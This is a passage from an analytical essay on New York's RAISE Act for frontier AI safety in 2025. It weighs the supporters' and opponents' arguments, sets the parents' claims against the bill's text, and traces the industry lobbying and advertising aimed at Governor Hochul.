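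Hochul also could not use the survey to choose between the June bill and a law closer to SB 53, since both would have matched a general description of safety testing and public accountability. When Beacon did its interviews, the bill still contained the annual audit and employee protections that the sponsors removed on 9 June. Supporters still kept citing the figure through the autumn. The petition's wording was more careful than most, since it claimed only that 84% supported "the bill's goals".

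### The case for a legal minimum

The supporters' main economic argument was that competition makes voluntary safety promises unreliable. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores wrote that no company wants its models to cause harm, but that a race to market punishes companies that act reasonably.

If two companies are about to finish rival models and one spends an extra three months testing for dangerous capabilities, the other can release first and take the customers. Next time, the careful company has a strong reason to cut its tests short, even if everyone in charge would prefer to finish them. A law that binds both companies can change this if the penalty for skipping the tests is worse than releasing second, but a voluntary promise doesn't, because a company might face no penalty for breaking it.

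Bores told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that RAISE would require less of companies than they had promised in the White House commitments and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. If he was right, a company that had kept its promises had little to fear from the bill and could benefit from it, because its competitors would have to do the same work.

The argument is a good explanation of why a company might want a rule it wouldn't follow alone, but it is less clear how much RAISE would have helped. The June bill let each company write its own safety and security protocol, subject to a general test of reasonableness, so a careful company could still have had to compete with one with a weaker protocol. The one common limit was the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation also might not deter a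 company with billions in revenue, although a court order to stop could cost it far more.

Bores also pointed to cybersecurity, where he said New York had already solved the same problem with minimum standards and transparency requirements. The comparison shows that a state can set rules for a fast-changing technology. But cybersecurity regulators can use a long history of break-ins to work out which precautions are reasonable, and there is no comparable record of disasters caused by frontier models.

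In the summer, the sponsors used the industry's own conduct to support their case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned in July that AI's ability to help create biological threats was becoming significant. In *Sam Altman is Right* (Gounardes, 2025), a joint statement, Gounardes and Bores replied that this was exactly why they had introduced the bill. Three weeks later, in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), they argued that companies that had chosen to sign the European Union's new code of practice for AI developers, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, could hardly call similar duties impossible. This is a fair argument that the duties were feasible, but a weaker one that New York needed its own law, since companies following the European code might already be doing much of what RAISE required.

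Supporters also argued for legislating early. Adam Billen of Encode told IAPP that RAISE would avoid a repeat of social media, where policymakers had waited until harm had occurred before passing significant legislation. The coalition letter of 17 November made the same comparison and said that more than a decade of unregulated social media had gravely harmed young people.

The comparison with social media supports acting early on AI, because a popular product is hard to regulate once millions of people and a rich industry depend on it. But the bill didn't address most of the problems the comparison brings to mind, since social media harmed many children gradually through ordinary use, while RAISE was about sudden disasters and serious crimes by machines.

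### How children became part of the argument

The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, had larger fears at first. In his March memo, Bores wrote of AI killing everyone. In May, he and Gounardes still put existential risk near the top of their opinion article, *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, writing that AI in the wrong hands "poses existential risks to humanity".

By the summer they were talking more about particular disasters. Their July and August statements both listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and severe financial crimes. They mentioned loss of control over AI only in the background material, where they quoted an international report on AI safety. Bioweapons and cyberattacks are easier to picture than extinction and closer to the bill's definition of critical harm.

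The campaign was referring to families by June. Shelter reported that 60% of voters thought RAISE would make families safer. Gounardes addressed his seatbelt comparison to parents in a statement that the New York State Senate published on the day of the vote. But he used the comparison to make the idea of safety rules familiar, and then described a bill to stop people from using AI to cause widespread harm.

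In November and December, the Tech Oversight Project and its allies focused on children. The coalition letter was mostly about young people and social media. The parents then wrote about mental health, emotional stability and the ability to function in school. On 20 December, the Tech Oversight Project celebrated the signing and credited parents first.

The change of emphasis toward children came mainly from new speakers joining the campaign, not from the bill's sponsors. The sponsors' joint release on 19 December, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), again gave bioweapons and automated crime as the dangers and did not mention children.

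It made sense to have parents appeal to Hochul. Bereaved families are hard for a politician to dismiss, and they have no financial stake in the outcome. Limits on children's use of technology were also popular that year. In the May Siena poll, voters overwhelmingly supported restricting students' use of smartphones in school. These reasons could explain why the campaign chose parents, but no document shows that they did.

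### What the June bill would have done for the parents

The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published the parents' letter in full, so readers can check its description of the bill against the bill itself.

| What the parents wrote | What the June bill required |
|---|---|
| It covered companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year | It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models |
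| Companies would report dangerous failures to the Attorney General before release | Companies would report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, whether or not the model was on the market |
| A company could not release a model that it found helped to produce bioweapons | Broadly correct, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable |
| A company could not release a model that it found evaded its own safety checks | Correct only if the evasion created an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
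| A company could not release a model that it found encouraged self-harm in minors | Almost certainly wrong |

The last claim mattered most to these parents, but it has the least support in the bill's text. The ban on release applied only to an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured. A chatbot that encouraged one child to commit suicide would have fallen far below that threshold.

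A lawyer could try to add cases together, since the June bill, unlike the final law, did not require all the victims to be hurt in a single incident, and a popular chatbot might harm more than 100 children over time. But the harm would still have to come about in one of the two ways the bill listed. One, a weapon of mass destruction, plainly doesn't fit. The other required a model to do something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Encouraging a suicide can be a crime, but a company could answer that a conversation with a child involves a human throughout. Nothing in the bill suggests that it was meant to cover such cases, and Bores had said from the start that everyday harms belonged in separate legislation.

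The bill's opponents described its effect on children's safety more accurately than the parents did. *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, a campaign page from the American Innovators Network, a group of startups and investors backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the law would have little effect on the safety of children or consumers. That was largely true of the harms the parents listed, but not of a biological attack or a major automated crime, which would endanger children along with everyone else.

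The parents' complaint about secrecy was stronger. They wrote that a developer that discovered an extreme safety problem could keep it to itself. RAISE would have required companies to publish their safety plans and report certain warning signs to the state, which might have encouraged more careful testing in general. But the duty to test concerned critical harm, so a company could have met it without checking how its chatbot talked to a depressed teenager.

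The letter also gave Hochul little reason to prefer the June bill to her own rewrite. The parents praised RAISE for relying on transparency instead of detailed mandates, "like California's newly enacted SB 53", the same week Hochul was proposing to bring the bill into line with SB 53. They also attributed the phrase "critical safety incidents" to RAISE, though it was California's term. They mentioned the ban on releasing dangerous models, the main provision that SB 53 lacked, but their first example of a danger was self-harm, which the ban was very unlikely to cover.

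They also assured the governor that the bill would create no new bureaucracy. Eight days later, the Tech Oversight Project welcomed the signing and listed a dedicated state office to oversee the law among the bill's achievements.

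## The objections to the bill and the replies

Opponents wrote most of their letters in May and June 2025, and the sponsors changed the bill partway through, so some complaints were fair at first but out of date by the vote. On 12 May, eight trade associations and policy groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, sent legislative leaders a joint letter, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (R Street Institute, 2025). Thirty investors, ten of them from Union Square Ventures, and the firm DCG followed on 29 May with a letter that appeared in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). Both letters objected to the yearly outside audit, which the sponsors dropped on 9 June. The AI Alliance (2025), which speaks for developers of open models, wrote on 10 June. On 17 June, NetChoice and another trade association asked Hochul to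 veto the bill.

Assembly Republicans were the only group of legislators that came close to rejecting the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who supported the bill, reported in his clause-by-clause reading, *RTFB the RAISE Act*, that 24 of them voted for it and 22 against. Assembly Democrats voted for it 95 to 0.

### Misuse by other people

In their letter of 12 May, the associations argued that a developer can't foresee everything strangers will do with a general-purpose model, let alone with the products other companies build on it. They compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. Writing for NetChoice in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) added that nobody blames the software company when a criminal types a fraudulent letter on a word processor. He argued that if developers were held responsible for other people's crimes, they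 would hold back useful products, because they could neither predict nor control those crimes.

The June version of the bill weakened this objection. Under the March print, a developer could be held responsible for any harm it had made substantially easier to inflict, and many useful tools make some harm easier. Under the June bill, it was responsible only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen and guarded against. Hedger, writing about the June bill, still complained that it made developers responsible for "unforeseen, creative misuses", which the new wording excluded almost by definition.

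The letters also gave the impression that developers would have to pay for the damage. Under the June bill, only the Attorney General could sue, and fines were capped regardless of the size of the disaster. The bill left other laws alone, so a victim suing for ordinary negligence might have cited a company's breach of the act as evidence of carelessness, which would have been a real but indirect cost to developers.

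The bill required developers to test a model for misuse and put safeguards in place before releasing it. Carmakers aren't liable for every speeding driver, but the law does make them fit seatbelts, so the opponents' comparison with cars doesn't help them much here. That is why Gounardes used the same comparison to argue for the bill.

On 17 June, the Computer & Communications Industry Association said the bill would remove the legal protections that developers use to manage the risk from third parties (CCIA, 2025). The March version had a clause with a similar effect, which voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability or passed it on to users. The June version did not include that clause, and it expressly allowed a developer to argue that someone else was to blame.

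### Open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer then has no way to watch for abuse or cut off a user, which a company can do when it keeps a model on its own servers. The AI Alliance argued that the bill therefore required open developers to prevent things they had no means of preventing. It said these developers would protect themselves by forbidding New York companies to use their models, and those companies would have to pay for closed models or use outdated ones. The group predicted a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state.

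The bill's text supports parts of this argument. Publishing a model's weights counted as deploying it, because the definition of deployment included making a model available for others to modify and copy. The developer's tests had to cover whether people could misuse the model, modify it or use it to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. This is hard to test for an open model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

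The ban on releasing dangerous models would also have restricted open developers more than closed ones. If a new model gave real help with making a biological weapon, a closed developer could add filters, monitor its users and perhaps reduce the risk to a reasonable level. An open developer might have to keep the weights private. Whether that is a flaw in the bill depends on whether anyone should publish such a model, which the AI Alliance's letter didn't address.

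After the vote, the AI Alliance put up a campaign page that overstated the bill's reach in several ways:

- It told readers that the bill had no exception for research and development, although training and evaluating a model did not count as deploying it.
- It claimed that developers would have to monitor how others used their models. The bill made them report incidents they learned of, but it set no duty to go looking.
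- It gave $5 million of spending on one model as enough to bring a developer under the law, leaving out the $100 million total.

The bill would probably not have covered the open models that startups were already using. Mowshowitz, citing the research group Epoch, thought only one model as of June 2025, xAI's Grok 3, was likely to have passed 10^26 operations. The AI Alliance's worry makes more sense for later, larger models.

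Bores didn't believe that developers would pull out of New York. He said in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* that they had no economic reason to, although he allowed for some "political pettiness". The state has the third-largest economy in the country, so a company that sells access to its models would lose a lot by leaving. His argument is weaker for a company that gives its model away, because it loses no sales when it excludes New Yorkers. But excluding them would still have been difficult, because the bill applied to any model operating even partly in the state, and a licence that bars New Yorkers doesn't stop them from downloading the model.

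### Startups and the $100 million threshold

The investors wrote mainly about the audit. They said that the business of auditing AI was so new that developers would face long delays, and that big companies would cope with these better than small ones. The sponsors removed the audit eleven days later, but opponents went on describing the bill as a threat to startups. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz, who quoted her, replied that not one of the 9,000 would have to do anything. (The letters of 12 and 29 May had both put the number of AI startups at just over 2,000.)

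The American Innovators Network argued that the bill could reach small companies despite its $100 million threshold. It claimed that the threshold counted spending over a company's whole life and on all the research behind its models, so that "every startup will eventually be covered".

The first half of the claim is correct, since the bill set no time limit on the total, but the second half is wrong. The June bill counted only the computing cost of a model's final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. It also counted only frontier models, so a startup that spent $2 million a year training small models would never have added anything to its total.

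An ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million by itself, so a company could not have crossed the threshold by training a series of cheaper models unless it used distillation. A company that only distilled other developers' frontier models, at a little over $5 million each, would have crossed it at about its twentieth model.

The network also warned that more efficient training would bring smaller organisations under the bill. Efficiency would more likely have had the opposite effect, because the bill's threshold was based on spending and efficient training costs less. The bill would have covered more companies if more of them had decided to spend at least $100 million on a model.

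A few startups could still have qualified. Safe Superintelligence, for example, is young and sells no products, and a $10 million fine would hurt such a company more than it would hurt Google. This is a fair argument for adding a revenue test, but it applies to a handful of very well-funded companies.

The better argument about startups was that the bill would indirectly hurt those that build on other companies' models. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, said the bill would keep New York's finance, advertising and medical industries from using the latest AI. The bill put no duties on a bank or hospital for using a model, so it could have hurt them only if developers withheld their models or charged more for them. The harm to startups depends on the same prediction.

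Bores answered the claim that regulation drives companies away by pointing to New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial institutions and its 2019 data-security law. "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware," he wrote. The example shows that an industry can operate under such rules, but it is less useful for predicting what the biggest AI developers would do, because they have their headquarters in California and weaker ties to New York than banks do.

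The sponsors did not always answer their opponents' arguments. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* reported on a memo in which the American Innovators Network attacked three AI bills and warned that teachers, domestic violence services and students could face legal trouble. RAISE could have applied to them only if they had spent $100 million training frontier models. Instead of saying so, Bores criticised Andreessen Horowitz for an unrelated hire, and Gounardes brought up the technology investors who had funded Donald Trump's campaign.

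### Vague terms

In his letter, Hedger objected to the phrases "unreasonable risk", "reasonable protections" and "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". He argued that no company could tell from these words whether it was obeying the law, given the technology's almost unlimited uses. The AI Alliance made the same complaint about the safety and security protocol, which it said would be busywork without clear standards for what made a protocol satisfactory.

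The bill's text supports this objection more than any of the others. The June bill defined "trade secret" at length but never defined "unreasonable" or "appropriate", and it gave no agency the power to write rules defining them. It also gave companies no set period to fix a problem before the Attorney General sued, so the first company to learn what "unreasonable" meant might have learned it by being sued. Hochul agreed at least in part. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she faulted the bill for lacking "adequate specificity".

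Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* went too far in claiming that the Attorney General would determine what counted as an unreasonable risk. She would have had considerable power in choosing whom to sue, but a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The bill also tied the size of any fine to how serious the violation was.

Supporters could reply that laws often use the word "reasonable". Bores noted that New York already required companies holding consumer data to keep reasonable security measures, and that the Attorney General had won cases under that standard. Mowshowitz thought the loose wording favoured the companies, because each could decide what to put in its protocol. A more exact bill would have had to specify which tests to run and which results should stop a release. The associations had already called the March print rigid,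 so they were unlikely to welcome that.

### Computing as a measure of danger

The AI Alliance repeated critics' complaint about the threshold in SB 1047. It called the number of training operations a "bad proxy for actual risk" and said the RAISE Act was "obsolete before it is even voted on" because small models were already competing with the largest ones.

The group was right that the threshold would miss some dangerous models. A company that trained one for $60 million would have had no duties unless it had already spent heavily on other frontier models and had made the new one by distillation. Covering a harmless model because it was expensive would have mattered less, since its developer could still have released it after writing plans and running tests. The threshold decided only which companies had those duties, while the ban on release depended on what the tests and other evidence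 showed about the model.

The alternative is to regulate models by what they can do, but a company often can't know that without testing, while it does know how much it has spent on computing. Such a law could make thousands of small developers test their models just to find out whether it applied to them, and the bill's opponents were saying that small developers couldn't afford such work. The AI Alliance's letter proposed no other measure. Its criticism is a good reason to let a regulator update the threshold, which the June bill didn't allow, but a weaker reason to have no law.

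The AI Alliance complained on its later campaign page that foreign developers would escape the bill. The bill made no exception for them, and Zeff's article named the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba among the bill's targets. Cheap electricity at home wouldn't have kept a foreign company under the threshold, because the bill priced all computing at American cloud rates. A developer that used too little computing to reach the threshold would have escaped wherever it was based, and collecting a fine from a company in China might have been difficult.

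### A patchwork of state laws

Developers offer the same model nationwide, and Hedger warned that contradictory state laws would make compliance a "nightmare". The American Innovators Network argued that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in regulating interstate commerce. The associations had complained in May that New York was making itself a national regulator, even of companies with no direct business in the state.

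The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better but didn't expect one. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Bores said the best version of the law was "one that exists".

The June bill partly met the complaint about New York's reach by covering only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model offered nationwide would still have qualified, and a company would be unlikely to write a separate safety plan for New York. In practice, New York would have been setting a rule for the country, as California often does. The sponsors had also cut a clause in the March version giving federal law precedence, but this made little difference because a valid federal law overrides a state one.

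In June 2025, no other state had a law like RAISE, so the patchwork of state laws was still only a prediction. It became a practical problem in September, when California enacted SB 53 with different definitions and thresholds. Hochul's rewrite then brought RAISE close to SB 53, but opponents disagreed about whether this was enough. Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment on the day she signed. American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked her for the amendments but said the law still added to a "growing patchwork". The Carnegie Endowment disagreed in February 2026, saying that RAISE harmonised with existing rules.

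Some used "patchwork" to mean state laws that conflict, which copying California's law largely solves. Others meant having state laws at all, which only Congress can change. The industry also wanted more than uniformity. According to anonymous sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the wording in RAISE to that in SB 53. The group declined to comment.

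Hedger also argued that the bill violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. In 2024, in a case brought by NetChoice, a federal appeals court found that California was compelling speech when it made businesses give opinions on the harm their websites might do. Hedger thought that having to describe ways to reduce critical harm was the same kind of compelled speech.

Much of the information the June bill required was closer to fact than opinion, such as which tests a company ran and who was in charge of compliance. The incident reports came nearer to Hedger's example, because the company had to explain why an event counted as evidence of greater risk. The California court's decision doesn't bind courts in New York. If Hedger's argument is sound, it also threatens SB 53 and the final law, which make companies describe how they handle catastrophic risks.

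### Whether the state needed the bill

The Chamber of Progress told Hochul in a letter quoted by Transformer that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". In their letter of 12 May, the associations had argued that the sponsors had to show that the bill's benefits would outweigh the cost of compliance and the loss of innovation. The American Innovators Network argued that the harms were hypothetical, that many developers already followed safety protocols, and that prosecutors could use existing criminal and consumer-protection law against anyone who misused AI.

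Bores replied by citing research in the journal Science showing that AI models could help non-experts understand how to make risky pathogens. He described MIT students with no science background who had used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to obtain them. He also wrote that, within hours of the release of Hexstrike-AI, a tool for testing computer defences, people on the dark web were discussing how to use it for attacks.

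These examples show that AI can make some early steps towards a disaster easier, but not that anyone has taken the later steps. Identifying a virus is much easier than growing and spreading it, and people who talk about an attack may never carry one out. Bores overstated his evidence when he wrote that the scenarios were "playing out today". But the associations were asking for proof that could come too late. If the danger is a rare event that kills hundreds of people, the clearest proof that the bill was needed would be the event itself. Existing criminal law would then punish the person responsible, if they were still alive, but it would not have made the developer test its model beforehand.

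The point about duplication is harder for both sides. If the big developers already did most of what the bill required, it would have required little more of them, which weakens the claim that it would stop innovation but also means it would have changed little. Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the bill, thought that most of the companies affected already published their safety plans and would only have to add the tests they intended to run. The main gain would then have been to make it illegal for them to stop doing what they already did.

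The associations also said the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities, and asked why it should exempt anyone if frontier models were so dangerous. The bill didn't name Empire AI, but it did exempt accredited universities doing academic research. The question was a good one, because a model that could help to make a weapon is no safer if it comes from a university. The associations concluded that the whole bill was unnecessary, but that doesn't follow, because the sponsors could as easily have fixed the inconsistency by removing the exemption.

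### Critics who wanted more

Some people who worried about catastrophic risk thought the bill required too little. Mowshowitz called it "insufficient on its own", though clearly better than no law. He observed that a company could publish a protocol saying it planned to run no tests and expected everything to be fine. The only checks would be public criticism or an Attorney General willing to argue in court that the company's precautions weren't appropriate.

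An Attorney General would have had some difficulty bringing that case. Without an outside audit, she would have had to persuade a judge that the risk of an event that had never happened was unreasonably high, and the company opposing her would have known far more about its model than the state did. The vague wording that worried developers could also have made the law hard to enforce.

Other supporters argued that the bill's modesty was a reason to sign it. In December, Tech Oversight's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) described the bill as "minimalist guardrails".

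### What the developers themselves said

Trade associations and investors wrote the opposition letters. None came from the five developers that MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* listed as covered by the bill, and an association's letter doesn't establish what each member thinks.

The day after the bill passed, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had no official position on it, but he listed several concerns. He objected to its broad definitions and said that a company might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted. He thought the 72-hour deadline would lead companies to report too much and distract them from serious problems. He also warned that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies.

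Bores replied publicly that some of this was misleading. He said the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on final training runs, and that courts normally reserved the largest fines for severe violations. New York's financial companies already had 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and the first report under RAISE could be short. He rejected a guaranteed chance to correct violations because he thought it would make enforcement ineffective. Gounardes told Zeff that Anthropic's criticism "misses the mark".

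The bill's text partly supports both Clark and Mowshowitz. Clark was right that the bill guaranteed no chance to correct a violation, and that even a late report could in principle bring a fine. But the court had to consider the severity of the violation, and the "smaller companies" he mentioned would have been small only in comparison with Google. His worry about excessive reporting is plausible, since many ordinary faults could count as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior" that no user had requested. The bill required a report only if the fault gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, though a cautious lawyer might have advised reporting anyway. Mowshowitz showed how little work a report would take by drafting a two-sentence sample.

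OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond when Zeff asked them about the bill that week. Their silence is weak evidence of their views, since companies ignore reporters for many reasons.

Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support after Hochul signed the bill in December. They told the New York Times that it was good to have similar laws in two large states. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, still preferred a single national standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". By then, Hochul and the Legislature had agreed to remove the ban on releasing dangerous models and to follow SB 53, which Anthropic had already endorsed. The companies were therefore supporting the rewrite, and their statements don't show that either would have accepted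 the June bill.

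## How both sides worked on the governor, June to December 2025

The industry groups that had failed to stop RAISE in the Legislature asked Hochul to veto it. Tech:NYC, which represents Google and Meta, asked before the end of June, according to National Law Review. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that the California investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto. Hochul had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI but hadn't said what she would do with RAISE.

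When Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September, the opponents gained an alternative to a veto. They could ask Hochul to sign the New York bill only if it was changed to match that law, which the industry already had to follow. In mid-November, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network (AIN) were still pressing her to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). By December, Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, was recommending the California law instead. In WRVO's public radio report *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025), she called it workable and said that copying it would create "a de facto national standard".

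Lobbyists for AI companies were also asking Hochul to drop the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was easier to grant than a veto, because she could sign the rest of the bill and claim both to support AI and to protect New Yorkers from it. She had championed state spending on AI computing and told reporters on 8 December that New York was "an AI supportive state", but in the same remarks she defended the right of governors to protect their citizens from AI.

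### Hired lobbyists and what they had to disclose

The most detailed lobbying figures are for AIN. Transformer found in state disclosure records that the group had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms for work in Albany and across the state in 2025. Under one agreement, J Strategies was to provide "hyperlocal activation services". The firm planned to recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and to mobilise others through social media, online petitions and community outreach. Local recruits were useful because a governor's aide can discount a paid lobbyist more easily than the owner of a local business. The agreement doesn't show how many people the firm recruited.

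The phrase "champion responsible AI" comes from AIN's agreement, but the San Francisco Public Press later attributed the campaign to Leading the Future, the super PAC network. The two groups are easy to confuse because Andreessen Horowitz backs both.

The $250,000 also doesn't measure spending on RAISE alone, since American Innovators Network was fighting other AI bills at the time. Its web page *Stop the RAISE Act*, which urged people to contact lawmakers, also attacked two other bills.

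State filings rarely allow a finer breakdown. New York lobbyists have to list the bills they work on but not whether they support or oppose them, an omission that Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026) criticized. The list also doesn't show how a company divided its money among the bills.

As a result, a large company's New York filing could look the same whether it wanted a bill passed, changed or vetoed. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like RAISE. Given what their trade groups were saying, they probably wanted to stop or weaken it, but the spending alone doesn't establish that. In California, according to the San Francisco Public Press, Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying to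 influence SB 53, which it ended up endorsing.

Reinvent Albany supported a 2026 proposal that would make lobbyists choose among four positions, including "opposition absent proposed amendments", which was roughly Tech:NYC's position by December 2025. Such a rule might have let New Yorkers follow Tech:NYC's move from seeking a veto to seeking a rewrite. Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin already require lobbyists to disclose their positions.

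Meta lobbied on its own account, was also represented by Tech:NYC, and belonged to the AI Alliance, which bought advertisements against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz worked through AIN. The lobbying contracts are in AIN's name, so it is unclear from their value how much of the money came from the firm.

On the day Hochul signed the bill, the sponsors said in a release on the New York State Senate website that they had won "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Reporters have itemised only roughly $400,000, made up of AIN's contracts and the known advertising by AIN and the AI Alliance, and some of that went towards fighting other bills. The sponsors may have been counting the companies' whole lobbying budgets in New York or the super PAC's money. Either could run to millions without being a measure of lobbying on RAISE.

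### Advertisements, form letters and text messages

Hochul faced re-election in November 2026, so opponents had reason to advertise to voters even though only she could veto the bill. AIN began advertising in early June, before the Legislature voted, and the AI Alliance began in late November. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported the AI Alliance's spending from Meta's public ad library. AIN's figures come from Transformer.

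| Advertiser and platform | Period | Spending | Reported audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIN on Google | Late June to early October | Almost $60,000 | Shown more than 6 million times |
| AIN on Facebook | Start of June to early August | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | Shown about 2 million times |
| AIN on X | Not reported | X provides no figures | Not reported |
| AI Alliance on Meta's platforms | From 23 November | Probably $17,000 to $25,000 | Perhaps more than 2 million people |

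The 6 million showings on Google may include many to the same person, so the number of people who saw an advertisement could be lower. The figures also don't measure how many viewers paid attention or changed their minds. AIN paid about $10 for every thousand showings on Google and about three times as much on Facebook.

Some of the Facebook advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor's office. Constituents who would never have written to Hochul on their own could send her staff a complaint in a minute or two. The supporters' petition worked the same way. Because such letters take so little effort, an experienced aide may not give them much weight. Transformer didn't report how many people sent AIN's letter.

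The advertisements on X warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". AIN did not respond to Transformer's repeated requests for comment.

The American Innovators Network (AIN) page *Stop the RAISE Act* asked readers to contact lawmakers. It cited the Assembly's A print, which the sponsors replaced shortly before the vote. When the campaign turned to the governor, another AIN page told readers to ask Hochul for a veto. On both pages, visitors who gave a telephone number and ticked a box agreed to receive recurring text messages and automated calls, so AIN could ask them to act again when the decision was close.

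David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect magazine, reported that AIN was sending New Yorkers "text blasts" in the weeks before the December deadline, urging them to oppose the bill. He didn't report how many people received the texts or whether they had signed up for them. Gounardes parodied the messages for the San Francisco Public Press, saying they claimed RAISE would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

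Gounardes also accused well-financed organisations of parachuting into New York. The complaint applies to both campaigns, since the American Innovators Network issued its statement on the signing from Washington and Encode, which was on his side, had most of its staff there.

Leading the Future added to the advertising in December, when it attacked RAISE in its first advertisement against Bores's run for Congress.

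### How universities became attached to the AI Alliance's campaign

The AI Alliance began running advertisements sixteen days before the Legislature delivered the bill to Hochul. In ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", it said the bill would slow a technology sector that supported 400,000 high-tech jobs. Most of those jobs had little to do with frontier models. On its own campaign page, the Alliance put the number of AI or AI-adjacent jobs in New York City at just over 40,000, and the bill placed duties on only a handful of developers.

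The alliance's members included Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle and other companies, as well as New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. These memberships connected the universities to the advertisements. The alliance presents itself as a place for companies and researchers to develop AI openly, and some of its projects, such as cataloguing datasets and ranking priorities for AI safety, fit that description. But it also lobbies, and it had opposed SB 1047 and President Biden's executive order on AI before it opposed RAISE.

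Field asked the universities whether they knew they had "inadvertently" become part of an advertising campaign against an AI safety bill. Only Northeastern responded, and it had not commented by the time the article appeared. There is therefore no evidence that any of them approved, paid for or knew about the advertisements. The headline's description of universities as "part of the push against" the bill implies a more active role than Field's reporting supports.

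The alliance's structure makes the universities' role even less clear. Field described the alliance as a nonprofit that had partnered with a trade association, and the AI Alliance said its letter to legislative leaders came from the "AI Alliance Association". Field didn't establish which body paid for the advertisements. If the association did, and the universities belonged only to the nonprofit, they were less directly connected to the campaign than the shared name suggests.

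Field also pointed to universities' ties with AI companies. Northeastern, for instance, has an agreement with Anthropic that gives 50,000 students and employees access to Claude, and a Carnegie Mellon professor sits on OpenAI's board. Such ties could make a university reluctant to criticise the industry, but they don't explain the advertisements, because Field listed neither Anthropic nor OpenAI among the alliance's members.

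The bill exempted academic research, so it posed little direct risk to the universities. On its campaign page, the alliance warned of one indirect risk, that companies might end research collaborations with the New York universities to avoid legal liability. That prediction depended on companies moving their research out of the state, and the alliance named none that planned to.

### Telephone calls and personal appeals

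On 13 June, the day after the vote, Bores wrote on X that Andreessen Horowitz had been calling members of the Legislature to rally opposition to the bill. National Law Review attributed the claim to him and did not confirm it independently. Bores could easily have heard about such calls from colleagues, and the firm's later support for the veto campaign makes them plausible, but he was also in a public fight with the firm.

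If the calls came before the vote, they had no visible effect in the Senate, though they might have influenced some of the Assembly Republicans who voted no. Calls after the vote would have had a different purpose, such as finding legislators to ask Hochul for a veto or changes.

Private contact with the governor's office is harder to trace. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he and Bores "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" while they negotiated the chapter amendment. He accused Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups of a "tag-team approach", but his examples, online advertisements and text messages, were public. He didn't describe what investors told Hochul's staff in private.

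Hochul's meeting records might eventually show whether she met donors around the time of their fundraisers. New York Focus' *As She Raises Millions, Hochul Isn’t Saying Who She’s Meeting With* (2026) estimated that, at the pace her office was releasing records, the public would not find out until after the November election.

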